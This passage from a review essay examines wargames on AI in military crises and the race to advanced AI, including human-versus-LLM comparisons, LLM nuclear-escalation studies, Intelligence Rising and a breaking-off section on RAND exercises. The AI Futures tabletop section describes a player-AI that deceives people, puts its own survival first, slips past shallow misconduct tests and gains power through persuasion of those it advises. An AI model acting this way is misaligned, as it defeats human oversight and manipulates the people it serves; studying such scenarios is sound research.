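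The cyber results apply most directly to AI that finds flaws in a rival's networks, since players would receive much the same briefing if a person had found the flaw. They may also apply to other tools meant to locate or disable nuclear forces. It is less clear how much players would trust an AI system's own estimate of its chances of success, or what they would do if a rival's AI suddenly cut off access they were relying on.

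Doubt about one's own forces should also be distinguished from doubt about a rival's. In the CSIS experiment, players who knew little about the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional attack, while many players in the nuclear command experiment said that doubts about their own command made them more cautious. This caution makes sense, because a nuclear threat is of little use to players who aren't sure their missiles will launch. The nuclear command experiment suggests that a government that began to distrust an AI system in its own nuclear command would be more likely to hold back than to fire early, but might also look for a way to launch without the system.

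Schneider and colleagues recommend that governments spread nuclear command across more nodes and connections, so that a rival can't be confident of shutting it down. Schneider's later *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Adding connections could therefore make deliberate escalation less likely but inadvertent escalation more likely. The wargame can't show which effect would be larger, because every team with the cyber weapon faced the same vulnerable rival. Designers could partly answer this fairly easily by telling some teams that the weapon has a 30 per cent chance of working and others 90 per cent.

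## The Stanford experiment on an AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

Researchers at Stanford varied a weapon's reliability in a similar way, but their weapon was an AI system for defending warships. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams and asked each team to advise an American president during a confrontation with China. An earlier version of the paper covered 107 experts. The players had backgrounds in universities, the armed forces, intelligence and other parts of government, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

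The researchers then had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, simulate teams in the same game. The experiment therefore also tests whether these models could replace human players.

### The crisis and its two moves

The scenario is set in 2026. The United States promises Taiwan new missiles, and China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. An American carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese maritime militia boats crowd dangerously close to its ships. The militia fire light weapons at a helicopter on its way to a damaged destroyer. Nobody is hurt and the American commander doesn't fire back, but his crews can't keep up with all the boats and aircraft around them.

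He asks for permission to switch on an AI system that links the group's defences, tells friend from foe and ranks targets. It can fire on its own or wait for a human order, and firing on its own makes the group 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

In the first move, each team randomly received one of four briefings. These differed in how often the AI system had correctly assessed threats in testing (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time) and in whether its crew had basic training or extensive preparation. Teams then recommended rules of engagement, which set out when a force may shoot, by ticking any of seven options. One was to fire at Chinese vessels that came close. Three others were to hold fire unless fired upon, to hold fire unless the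 president approved, and to hold fire at all costs. The last three were to let the AI choose targets and fire, to let it choose targets for a person to fire at, and to have a person do both.

The second move began three days later. Whatever the team had recommended, the president had switched the system on, and a destroyer connected to it had fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Teams randomly received one of two accounts of China's posture. In one, Xi Jinping had said in a secret speech that the time was right to take Taiwan, and China claimed control of the surrounding sea and air. In the other, China condemned the shooting and announced exercises, but it also called for calm, and the militia had left the area around the carrier group. The teams could choose any of 14 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations, a military draft and an attack. Together, the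 two moves offered 21 possible actions.

A team's choices in the first move had no effect on the second. This made the teams easy to compare, but even a team that had wanted to keep the system switched off had to deal with the system misfiring. China's moves followed a script instead of being chosen by players.

### What "no effect" means here

China's posture affected what the human teams chose. Lamparth and colleagues found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. The sample is far too small to conclude from this that experts don't care whether an AI weapon works or whether its crew can handle it.

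Each team gave one joint answer, so the experiment has 48 observations, not 214, and about 24 teams read each version of the accuracy briefing. Suppose half of the teams with the less accurate system would let the AI choose targets, and a share *p* of the other teams would. The standard error of the gap between the two groups, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24 + *p* × (1 − *p*) / 24)

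The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. An observed difference is significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold to 80 per cent. If the true rates are 50 and 86 per cent, the standard error is about 12.4 percentage points, and 2.8 times that is 35 points. Slightly more exact methods give 36 or 37. The smallest rise the experiment could reliably detect is therefore from 50 to about 86 per cent, or from 12 of 24 teams to 21.

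A rise from 50 to 70 per cent would matter a great deal to a navy, but an experiment of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. Detecting it reliably would take about 93 teams in each group, or around 830 people in total at this experiment's average team size.

There is good reason to expect accuracy to matter, because in 300 encounters the system would make 3 to 15 mistakes in the high-accuracy version and 45 to 90 in the low-accuracy one. Players may have expected a person to catch the mistakes, which would fit the 2025 Hoover game, where every group required a human order before the system could fire. The briefing also didn't say what kind of mistakes the system made. If some teams worried about it shooting at a fishing boat and others about it missing an incoming missile, their responses could have cancelled out.

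The posture result is more convincing, since an effect that can be detected with so few teams is probably large. However, the published table lists it only as an "effect", without a size. The two accounts of China also differed in several ways, so teams may have responded to Xi's intentions or to the boats having left.

### How the simulated teams played

Lamparth and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The results are dated, because much more capable models have replaced all three. Each model simulated ten teams of six players and ran each team through all eight combinations of briefings, for a total of 80 games. A single model wrote the whole team's discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and then gave the team's answers. The researchers based the simulated players' ages, experience and other traits on the first 107 human players.

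| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the weapon's accuracy | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Effect of crew training | Not detected | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Effect of China's posture | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Actions with no significant difference from human teams | – | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
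| Aggressive in move two after aggression in move one | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Aggressive in move two after de-escalation in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The matches in the fourth row have the same weakness as the "no effect" results, because they only mean that the researchers couldn't detect a difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if half of the human teams took an action, about three quarters of the simulated teams would have to take it for the researchers to reliably detect the gap. These counts therefore probably overstate the true agreement.

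GPT-4o, the newest of the three, matched the fewest actions. This may be partly because its answers varied less, which makes small differences easier to detect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a review of research on models in simple games, reports that models become more predictable as they become more capable.

The last two rows depend on a broad definition of aggression. Lamparth and colleagues count 12 of the 14 second-move responses as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo through deterrence. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

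In the first move, all three models were more likely than human teams to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, as long as a person gave the order to fire. After the misfire, all the models were more likely than people to expand weapons production, but their other frequent choices differed. GPT-3.5 often called up civilian reserves, GPT-4 chose domestic intelligence and GPT-4o chose special operations. GPT-3.5 also opened fire on nearby Chinese vessels more often than either of the other models, by 23 percentage points. If a government had used one of these models to predict an expert team's advice, the prediction would have depended on which model it used.

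When the instructions included the president's three priorities, GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire. One priority was to avoid escalation, but protecting American lives ranked above it, which may be why the models became more forceful.

Longer simulated discussions also led to more aggressive choices. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought aggression closer to that of human teams, but all three models also chose more actions in total, which took them further from human play. Adjusting the length to match human teams on one measure would make the match on the other worse.

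A bigger problem is that changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to any of the models' actions. This was true even when Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". People's backgrounds seem to matter much more in human games, as the split between RAND's mathematicians and social scientists suggests. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) addresses the same weakness, arguing that giving models richer personas doesn't make them represent individual people accurately.

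The simulated debates were also poor. Almost every player spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others, except when the accuracy of the AI weapon came up. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and telling the players to reach an agreement through discussion didn't change it. GPT-4's debates were better than GPT-3.5's, so newer models may well have improved. But a researcher who values the reasoning in a wargame more than the decisions would have learned very little from these transcripts.

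### A human committee against GPT-4

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game run by George Mason University in December 2023 that adapted the Stanford scenario and added a live opponent. Nine people played a committee of senior American officials, and GPT-4 played a committee with the same nine roles. A human team playing China responded to each committee separately over three turns.

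The human committee was more aggressive than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a stranded American destroyer, while GPT-4's orders limited the fleet to defensive action. After China threatened trade routes and jammed communications, the humans prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait and ordered a covert cyberattack to stop the jamming. GPT-4 recommended better cyber defences, diplomacy and limited sanctions. In the last turn, the humans answered a Chinese embargo with much larger sanctions, including some on Xi.

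China then backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands that Taiwan controls, and prepared to invade Taiwan itself. China's players backed down against the humans even though the committee had decided not to use force to defend these islands. Jaffer and Jones think that the humans' threats deterred China and that GPT-4's caution encouraged it.

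That explanation is plausible, but this was one game. China's players were American staff members who weren't fully separated from the human committee's meetings, so they may have known more about the committee's resolve than a real adversary would. GPT-4 also didn't answer some questions, and the organisers didn't repeat them, to keep the game realistic.

The game illustrates a weakness in counting aggressive choices. The human committee made more of them, yet its crisis ended more peacefully. The Stanford experiment had no live opponent, so a threat that would have deterred China would have received the same score as one that would have started a war.

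### Newer models and nuclear weapons

Restraint like GPT-4's was less common in early games played only by models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model play eight nations for 14 turns, with 27 actions to choose from. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks. No human teams played the same game, so the results don't show whether people would have been more careful. The models are also as dated as those in the Stanford experiment.

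In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

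In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides also made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of games, and this is the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned GPT-5.2's smaller escalations into it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

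GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

People might also have used nuclear weapons more readily in Payne's game, so these rates may be less alarming than they look next to the Cold War games, in which Pauly found that officials usually decided against nuclear attacks. Payne had no human players, and his game gave both sides reasons not to back down. A side could win outright, and in some games Claude's reasoning cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again".

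League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result at first. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and could propose any move. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only after a further change, when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

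### Why the results disagree

The five games differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute their results to a single cause.

| Game | Who decided | Opponent | Goals | Choices | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Human teams and three models, separately | Scripted | Protect lives, then ships, then avoid escalation | Menus over two moves | Partial match between people and models |
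| Jaffer and Jones | Human committee and GPT-4, separately | Human team | Players ranked seven goals | Written plans and menus over three turns | Humans more aggressive |
| Rivera and colleagues | Five models | Copies of the same model | Part of each nation's description | Menu over 14 turns | Some escalation, rare nuclear attacks |
| Payne | Three models | Another model or a copy | Winning a crisis, sometimes by a deadline | Menu over about 16 turns on average | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
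| League and Dawson | AI players | AI players | Self-chosen, then an explicit one for Red | Any move, over several turns | Nuclear use only with the explicit goal |

The percentage of games with nuclear use means little without the number of turns, because length alone could account for much of the difference in these percentages between sets of games. If a side has a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in any given turn, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10 per cent over two turns and 56 per cent over 16, even though it is no more aggressive in the longer game.

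The goals are another likely cause. League and Dawson's own comparison supports this, but it used only a few runs of each version. They also note that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the free choice of moves, and say they don't know which mattered. The Stanford results add some support, since GPT-3.5 fired more often once it had the president's priorities. So does *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them for coercion, and instructions emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation.

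Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, blame the models' training texts, which they say contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about de-escalation. They could also be right. Payne's models behaved differently from one another under similar instructions, so the instructions can't explain everything. On a benchmark described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, also escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An objective may bring out a tendency that the model picked up in training.

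Researchers could separate some of these explanations with a fairly simple experiment. They could give both models and people four versions of the same crisis, with or without an explicit objective and with either a menu or a free choice of moves. If people with an objective used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, the design of the game would be the main problem. If only the models used them that often, their training would be a more likely cause.

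### Whether models can stand in for players

The main attraction of models is that they make large samples practical. The 186 teams needed to detect a moderate effect of the weapon's accuracy would be very hard to recruit from a small pool of experts, but a researcher could simulate them quickly. Payne argues that models could play thousands of games across many scenarios to test how stable deterrence is, provided that researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. Lamparth and colleagues warn about using models in place of human advisers, but they also think models could help states test more ways of avoiding inadvertent escalation.

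Some evidence suggests that models resemble people on average. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced the same pattern of treatment effects as the human teams, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced human behaviour in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. The Stanford pattern is weak support, though, because in two of the three results that match, no effect was detected in either the human teams or the models.

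Running more simulated games also doesn't bring the result closer to what people would do. Suppose 40 per cent of human teams would open fire, but a model does so in 60 per cent of its games. After a thousand runs, the estimate would be 60 per cent, give or take 3 points. It would still be about 20 points too high, but it would look more trustworthy than a result from 48 human teams.

Averages also hide the unusual decisions that matter most in a crisis. In the experiment on cyberattacks against nuclear command, only about eight of 97 teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. A model that always played like a typical team would have missed all of these cases. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that people play with more variety than newer models in a simplified race to develop AI. The models' lack of variety is a serious objection to using them to estimate how often rare events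 will happen.

Small changes to the set-up can also affect how the models behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English and investigates whether prompts in other languages could make models more restrained. People are also sensitive to wording, but a researcher using a model has to choose its language, instructions and length of discussion, and has no obvious way to know which combination would make it behave most like a real cabinet.

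Comparing models with too few people doesn't show which models choose more like humans. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares the choices of six models with those of one human participant in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. In the first round, some models picked the same naval patrol as the human, and others preferred military exercises with allies. But another person might have chosen the exercises.

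A better test would have models predict the results of human games that they couldn't have seen. The Stanford results are no longer suitable because the paper and most of its data are public, and newer models may have trained on them. Researchers would need to run human teams through several new scenarios, keep the results private, and check whether the models reproduced both the average and the spread of the teams' choices. Even if a model passed, the result would justify trusting it only in similar crises.

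Until someone does this, models are more useful for preparing human games than for replacing them. A trial run with models could reveal a confusing briefing or a missing option before the experts arrive. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering propaganda that the human committee hadn't considered. The committee's members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if an aide or an AI had suggested them.

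League and Dawson also criticise human games for their small samples. Separately, they argue that because governments will probably use AI to inform security decisions, a realistic game should give models the same role. The model would act as an AI adviser, and researchers could study when the human players followed its advice.

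## Games about the race to advanced AI

In the Stanford experiment, players dealt with a crisis that had already begun. Other games cover the years before a crisis, when governments and companies decide how fast to build AI, how much to spend on safety and whether to agree on limits. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out in a loose form in 2017 and gave structured rules in 2019.

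The game's designers wanted to explore plausible futures and to make players aware that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They describe it as mainly a teaching game, so the races that occur in it may partly reflect what it was designed to teach.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes. Each round represents two years, so a full game covers roughly a decade.

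Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. In each round it chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and it may keep one of them secret. It also assigns its "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power, to research projects. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose.

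A facilitator then works out the results, doing the job of a control team. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. If the facilitator gave an action three dice and required at least one success, it would work with probability 1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 70 per cent. The facilitator also narrates the story and decides the actions of any actors not played by a team, such as the US Congress or rival companies.

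Research follows a technology tree, in which players have to make basic advances before the ones that depend on them. One branch covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Many advances earn points. A general language model brings in talent, a product that continues a user's text adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds soft power. A team that leads in research can therefore use these gains to extend its lead. New products also cause problems, such as job losses and disinformation, which reduce a shared score for global stability unless somebody deals with them.

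Two kinds of transformative AI are at the top of the tree. One is AGI, which here means a system that pursues goals on its own, and the other is a broad collection of AI services. A team that builds either one must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

A team wins if it builds transformative AI safely, or if one of its four scores stays three points above everyone else's for a full round. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone builds unsafe transformative AI. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together.

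### One game, move by move

In one online game, two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The facilitator and three of the five players later published their own accounts of it.

China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. China's player had played the game before and secretly invested in more cyber power from the first round. In public, China spent soft power to press the United States and Alphabet to share their AI research. Alphabet developed new products and hired more researchers.

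The American players wanted to cooperate and began with a pledge to publish all safety research. Over six years of game time, this grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Under it, the United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, and China would do the same with Tencent. Ships from both countries sank in a clash near Taiwan, but the two governments de-escalated because the AI talks would otherwise have stopped.

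The agreement had no inspectors and no arbiter. It also didn't bind companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, and they kept advancing. In a late draft, China's player had left out the line in which China promised not to hack anyone and gave up a point of cyber power. The American player was rushing to sign before the round ended and didn't notice.

China's lead in cyber power then grew close to the margin it needed to win. To prevent this, the American players agreed to tolerate Alphabet's research on autonomous cyber weapons, which broke their own agreement. Alphabet went much further and researched human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI. Its player reasoned that somebody was going to build transformative AI and that Alphabet had done the most safety work. The player had wanted to do this secretly but didn't understand the rules on secret actions, so everyone saw it.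 The American players, who had already used both of their actions and had about two minutes to respond, did nothing.

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the company lost most of its talent. The American players offered to submit to Chinese leadership if that would stop the race, but their dice roll failed. They then backed Alphabet, which used its last point of talent on a failed attempt to build AGI. The United States also launched nuclear weapons at China's technology companies and cyber forces. China still won through its cyber power. It spent years checking its AI services before deploying them, rolled a safe result and set up a communist world government.

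One of the American players later regretted telling Alphabet that the United States would look the other way, instead of trying harder to stop China from winning by other means, and felt uneasy about having backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI. A simple calculation shows when such a gamble makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a team's own AI turns out safe, and value the team's own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at *w*. The gamble is worth *p* and letting the rival win is worth *w*, so the team should gamble only if *p* is greater than *w*. A competitive player will tend to set *w* close to zero, and then almost any chance of success looks good enough. The American player realised too late that a Chinese victory was better than everyone losing.

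China's player expected people interested in AI safety to be kind and cooperative, and asked for the role to show them how a ruthless government could exploit that. The deception is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would behave. But the lack of inspectors and the companies outside the deal would have been problems no matter who played China, and negotiators could check a real draft for both.

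### What three facilitators remember

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The data are the recollections of three senior facilitators, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, who had filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, gave each of them their own forms as a reminder before they separately listed what they had learned. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped their answers into themes.

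All three had helped design the game and regularly swapped lessons while running it. They acknowledge that this makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They also rarely give counts, so a pattern they saw in "most games" could have appeared in 25 games or in 40.

The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Eight games were played fully online. All but one of the rest took place in Europe or the United States, and none took place in China.

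With those limits, the facilitators report that almost every game involved a race. When research was public, the companies nearly always competed to advance fastest. In most games governments also raced by backing their own companies, and in a large minority of games they competed directly. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on safety as transformative AI got closer. Teams that were behind sometimes attacked the leader.

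No team that was ready to deploy transformative AI ever waited because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. This claim is hard to reconcile with the game described above, in which China spent years on safety checks. That delay may not count, because China had already won and no longer had a serious rival, or that game may not have been one of the 43. The facilitators may also have forgotten it, and a written record of every game would remove that doubt.

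Agreements to slow AI down or develop it jointly were rare. Some teams tried to negotiate one near the end of the game, but under time pressure they usually couldn't find terms that satisfied both governments. If they signed an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated.

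Poor cybersecurity undermined many leads. The theft of research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) was among the most common events in the games. By the late rounds, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a single theft could erase a lead built over years. The victims often didn't expect it. The facilitators think building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up armed forces, partly because teams could do it in secret. Players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than using force, much as teams in the nuclear command experiment saw a cyberattack as the milder option.

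Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before anyone reached transformative AI also helped, because it left time to check that the technology was safe. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but this was not enough for a good outcome without coordination.

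The facilitators also came to believe in a less familiar condition, that each side needs a guarantee that it will keep its own government and values if the other side builds advanced AI first. Without one, the side that was behind sometimes started a conflict even when the leader had worked hard on safety. If the facilitators are right, a treaty on AI safety alone might leave the main reason for fighting in place. The idea deserves testing, but nobody has run matched games with and without such a guarantee, and governments might not believe a promise that players accept in a game.

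### What the rules could have produced by themselves

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to reckless use of unsafe technology. That claim is too strong, because the rules and the facilitators' rulings made many of the results more likely.

| Result | Rule or ruling that favours it | What the players contributed |
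|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early | Government teams often stuck to familiar problems such as disinformation |
| Teams race | A rival's victory ends the game, and research earns points for more research | Some American companies hid their work from their government |
| Someone breaks an agreement | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will cheat | Each party chose whether to comply |
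| Theft wipes out a lead | Teams can act secretly, and cyber power is also a way to win | Players chose whom to rob and when, and many neglected defence |
| China controls its companies more easily | The American government has to pass extra checks to nationalise a company | The Chinese government and company teams worked together without being told to |

The secret question also makes cheating look more common than it is. Suppose each of four parties independently cheats 20 per cent of the time. At least one of them would then cheat in about 59 per cent of agreements (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>), even though each party usually keeps its word. The question may also give players the idea of cheating, much as the response form may have given players ideas in the nuclear command experiment.

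Races also ended so badly partly because each team that builds transformative AI in the last round rolls separately for safety, and one failure ruins the outcome. If each team has a 70 per cent chance of safety, the chance that all succeed is 49 per cent with two teams and 34 per cent with three. Real races could well carry this danger, but the game can't be evidence for it because its rules assume it.

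The fixed ending is another problem, because a team that delays deployment in the final round knows it will have no later round in which to benefit. This could explain much of the refusal to delay. Organisers could test this by ending some games at a random point, or by telling players before they decide whether to deploy that several rounds remain.

Payoffs can affect cooperation even in a mathematical model with no human players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analysed a race between states, then added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI pursuing unintended goals. These risks could create conditions for cooperation. The designers of Intelligence Rising could make a similar change by adding a joint victory for the teams. If agreements then lasted longer, the earlier failures would have come partly from how the game defined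 winning, not only from mistrust.

Some results depend more on the players' assumptions than on the rules. The facilitators report that agreements tended to collapse when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Dice settled the election, and the players then chose what a Republican president would do. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from one party to the other. They also report that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. Since most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were worried about AI, this may only show what such people would do if they governed China.

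In 2019 the designers made AI progress in the game faster than they thought likely, partly to shake players' confidence and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. They later judged that pace surprisingly accurate. This supports their technology tree, but it doesn't make the game's treaties and wars any more reliable.

### RAND's Tsunami

Intelligence Rising mostly leaves life after transformative AI to the facilitator's closing story. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that covers both the development and deployment of AGI. RAND designed it to explore how AGI would affect relations between states. It focuses on the decisions national leaders would make as they brought AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges.

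The wider scope is useful because what leaders expect after the race should affect how they run it. In the calculation above, a government that expected to live reasonably well under a rival's lead would have a high *w*, and therefore less reason to gamble on an unsafe system. Players have to guess at *w* if the game stops when somebody builds AGI.

RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave, how to design such games and how to apply them to policy questions. It presents the game as a way to explore uncertainties and begin to understand AGI's effect on geopolitics, which is a more modest aim than testing whether a particular policy works. RAND's two-hour exercises have a different aim and put players in the middle of a sudden AI crisis.

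### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise for about a dozen people based on AI 2027, its scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session in which one person played the American president, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. AI progress followed the AI 2027 forecast whatever the players did to prepare, so the exercise explores how people would respond to such rapid progress but can't show whether the forecast is right.

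One player is the AI, and dice determine its values. It can bargain, deceive people and wait, whereas in Intelligence Rising a dice roll at the end of the game determines whether AI is safe. Adler, an AI researcher, played an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. He points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could. But a person given the role of a rogue AI may also be keener to cause trouble than a real system would be, and it's hard to know which error is larger.

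Because the timetable is fixed, the organisers can change one government's policy and see how the story differs. One participant played in two such runs. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even an economic partner such as Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. China went along with the pause because the alternative was an American victory in the race.

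In the second run, China was the worried and competent government, and it would accept neither a catastrophe nor American dominance. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected in real life. This time the AIs won easily. China could put safety first and devote its resources to computing power, but it had almost nothing to offer a leading country that didn't fear losing control of AI. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal and wanted to try again.

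The AI in the second run sought power within certain ethical limits. American companies tested mainly for blatant misconduct, so they missed it. Every important person had AI advisers, so the AIs could achieve much through persuasion, and they used people's disagreements to advance their own goals. At one point, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. A strike meant to slow the race could therefore make control of Taiwan more valuable. In an invented example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, a month's production equals 3 per cent of the total. If missiles destroy 80 units, it equals 15 per cent of what remains.

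### What paired runs and players' accounts can show

A pair of runs like this can show how much a policy depends on who adopts it. Both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but only the United States had enough influence to get others to stop. Someone could have guessed this from a table of each country's computing power, but the runs also show how the attempt might fail, such as when China makes an offer that nobody dares to support.

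We can't tell from these two runs how large the difference is, because each version was run only once and the policy wasn't the only thing that varied. The AI's values, for example, were drawn at random. If they were dangerous half the time, the two runs would differ in this respect half the time. Organisers should give the AI the same values in both versions, start both on the same date and recruit similar groups of players. If they ran each version four times and the humans won every American-led game and lost every Chinese-led one, chance alone would produce that split only 1 time in 70. The eight games would need about 96 people, which is a lot for an afternoon's exercise but fewer than half the number in the Stanford experiment.

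The American-led run also skips the hardest political step by giving the United States a government that already wants a pause. In Intelligence Rising, a player usually had to persuade the others, and few games reached an agreement. One possible reading of the two sets of games is that a pause can work once the leading country commits to it, and that getting this commitment is the main obstacle. But the games differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A run with an American president who is lukewarm about a pause would be more informative, because China's players would then have someone to persuade.

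A single player's account is weaker evidence than even one pair of runs, because there is nothing to compare it with. It can't show how often an agreement collapses, and people are more likely to write about dramatic games than dull ones. The facilitator of the Singapore Agreement game called it the most interesting he had run since the game went online. Players also remember the same events differently. One American player recalled that the agreement was in force by the second or third round, while Alphabet's player described later talks that ended without a signature.

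These accounts are most useful for explaining why players acted as they did. Alphabet's player had meant to hide the research but misunderstood a rule, so anyone who saw only the moves would conclude that Alphabet had openly defied a treaty. Organisers could collect a short written account from every player before the debrief, while the reasons are fresh and nobody has heard the others' versions. They could also publish these accounts, including those from uneventful games.

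## RAND's exercises on a sudden AI crisis

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players have two hours to advise the American president on an AI crisis that has already begun, whereas games about the race to advanced AI give players years of game time to prepare. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time around when RAND published its first results in October 2025. That works out to 13 or 14 players per run.

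In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect the United States to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents rather than in advance, because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. Officials can still prepare for those incidents, so RAND uses the exercises to identify the questions that players need to answer, the capabilities they wish they had, and the playbooks (ready-made plans) that somebody should have written beforehand.

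### The Day After method

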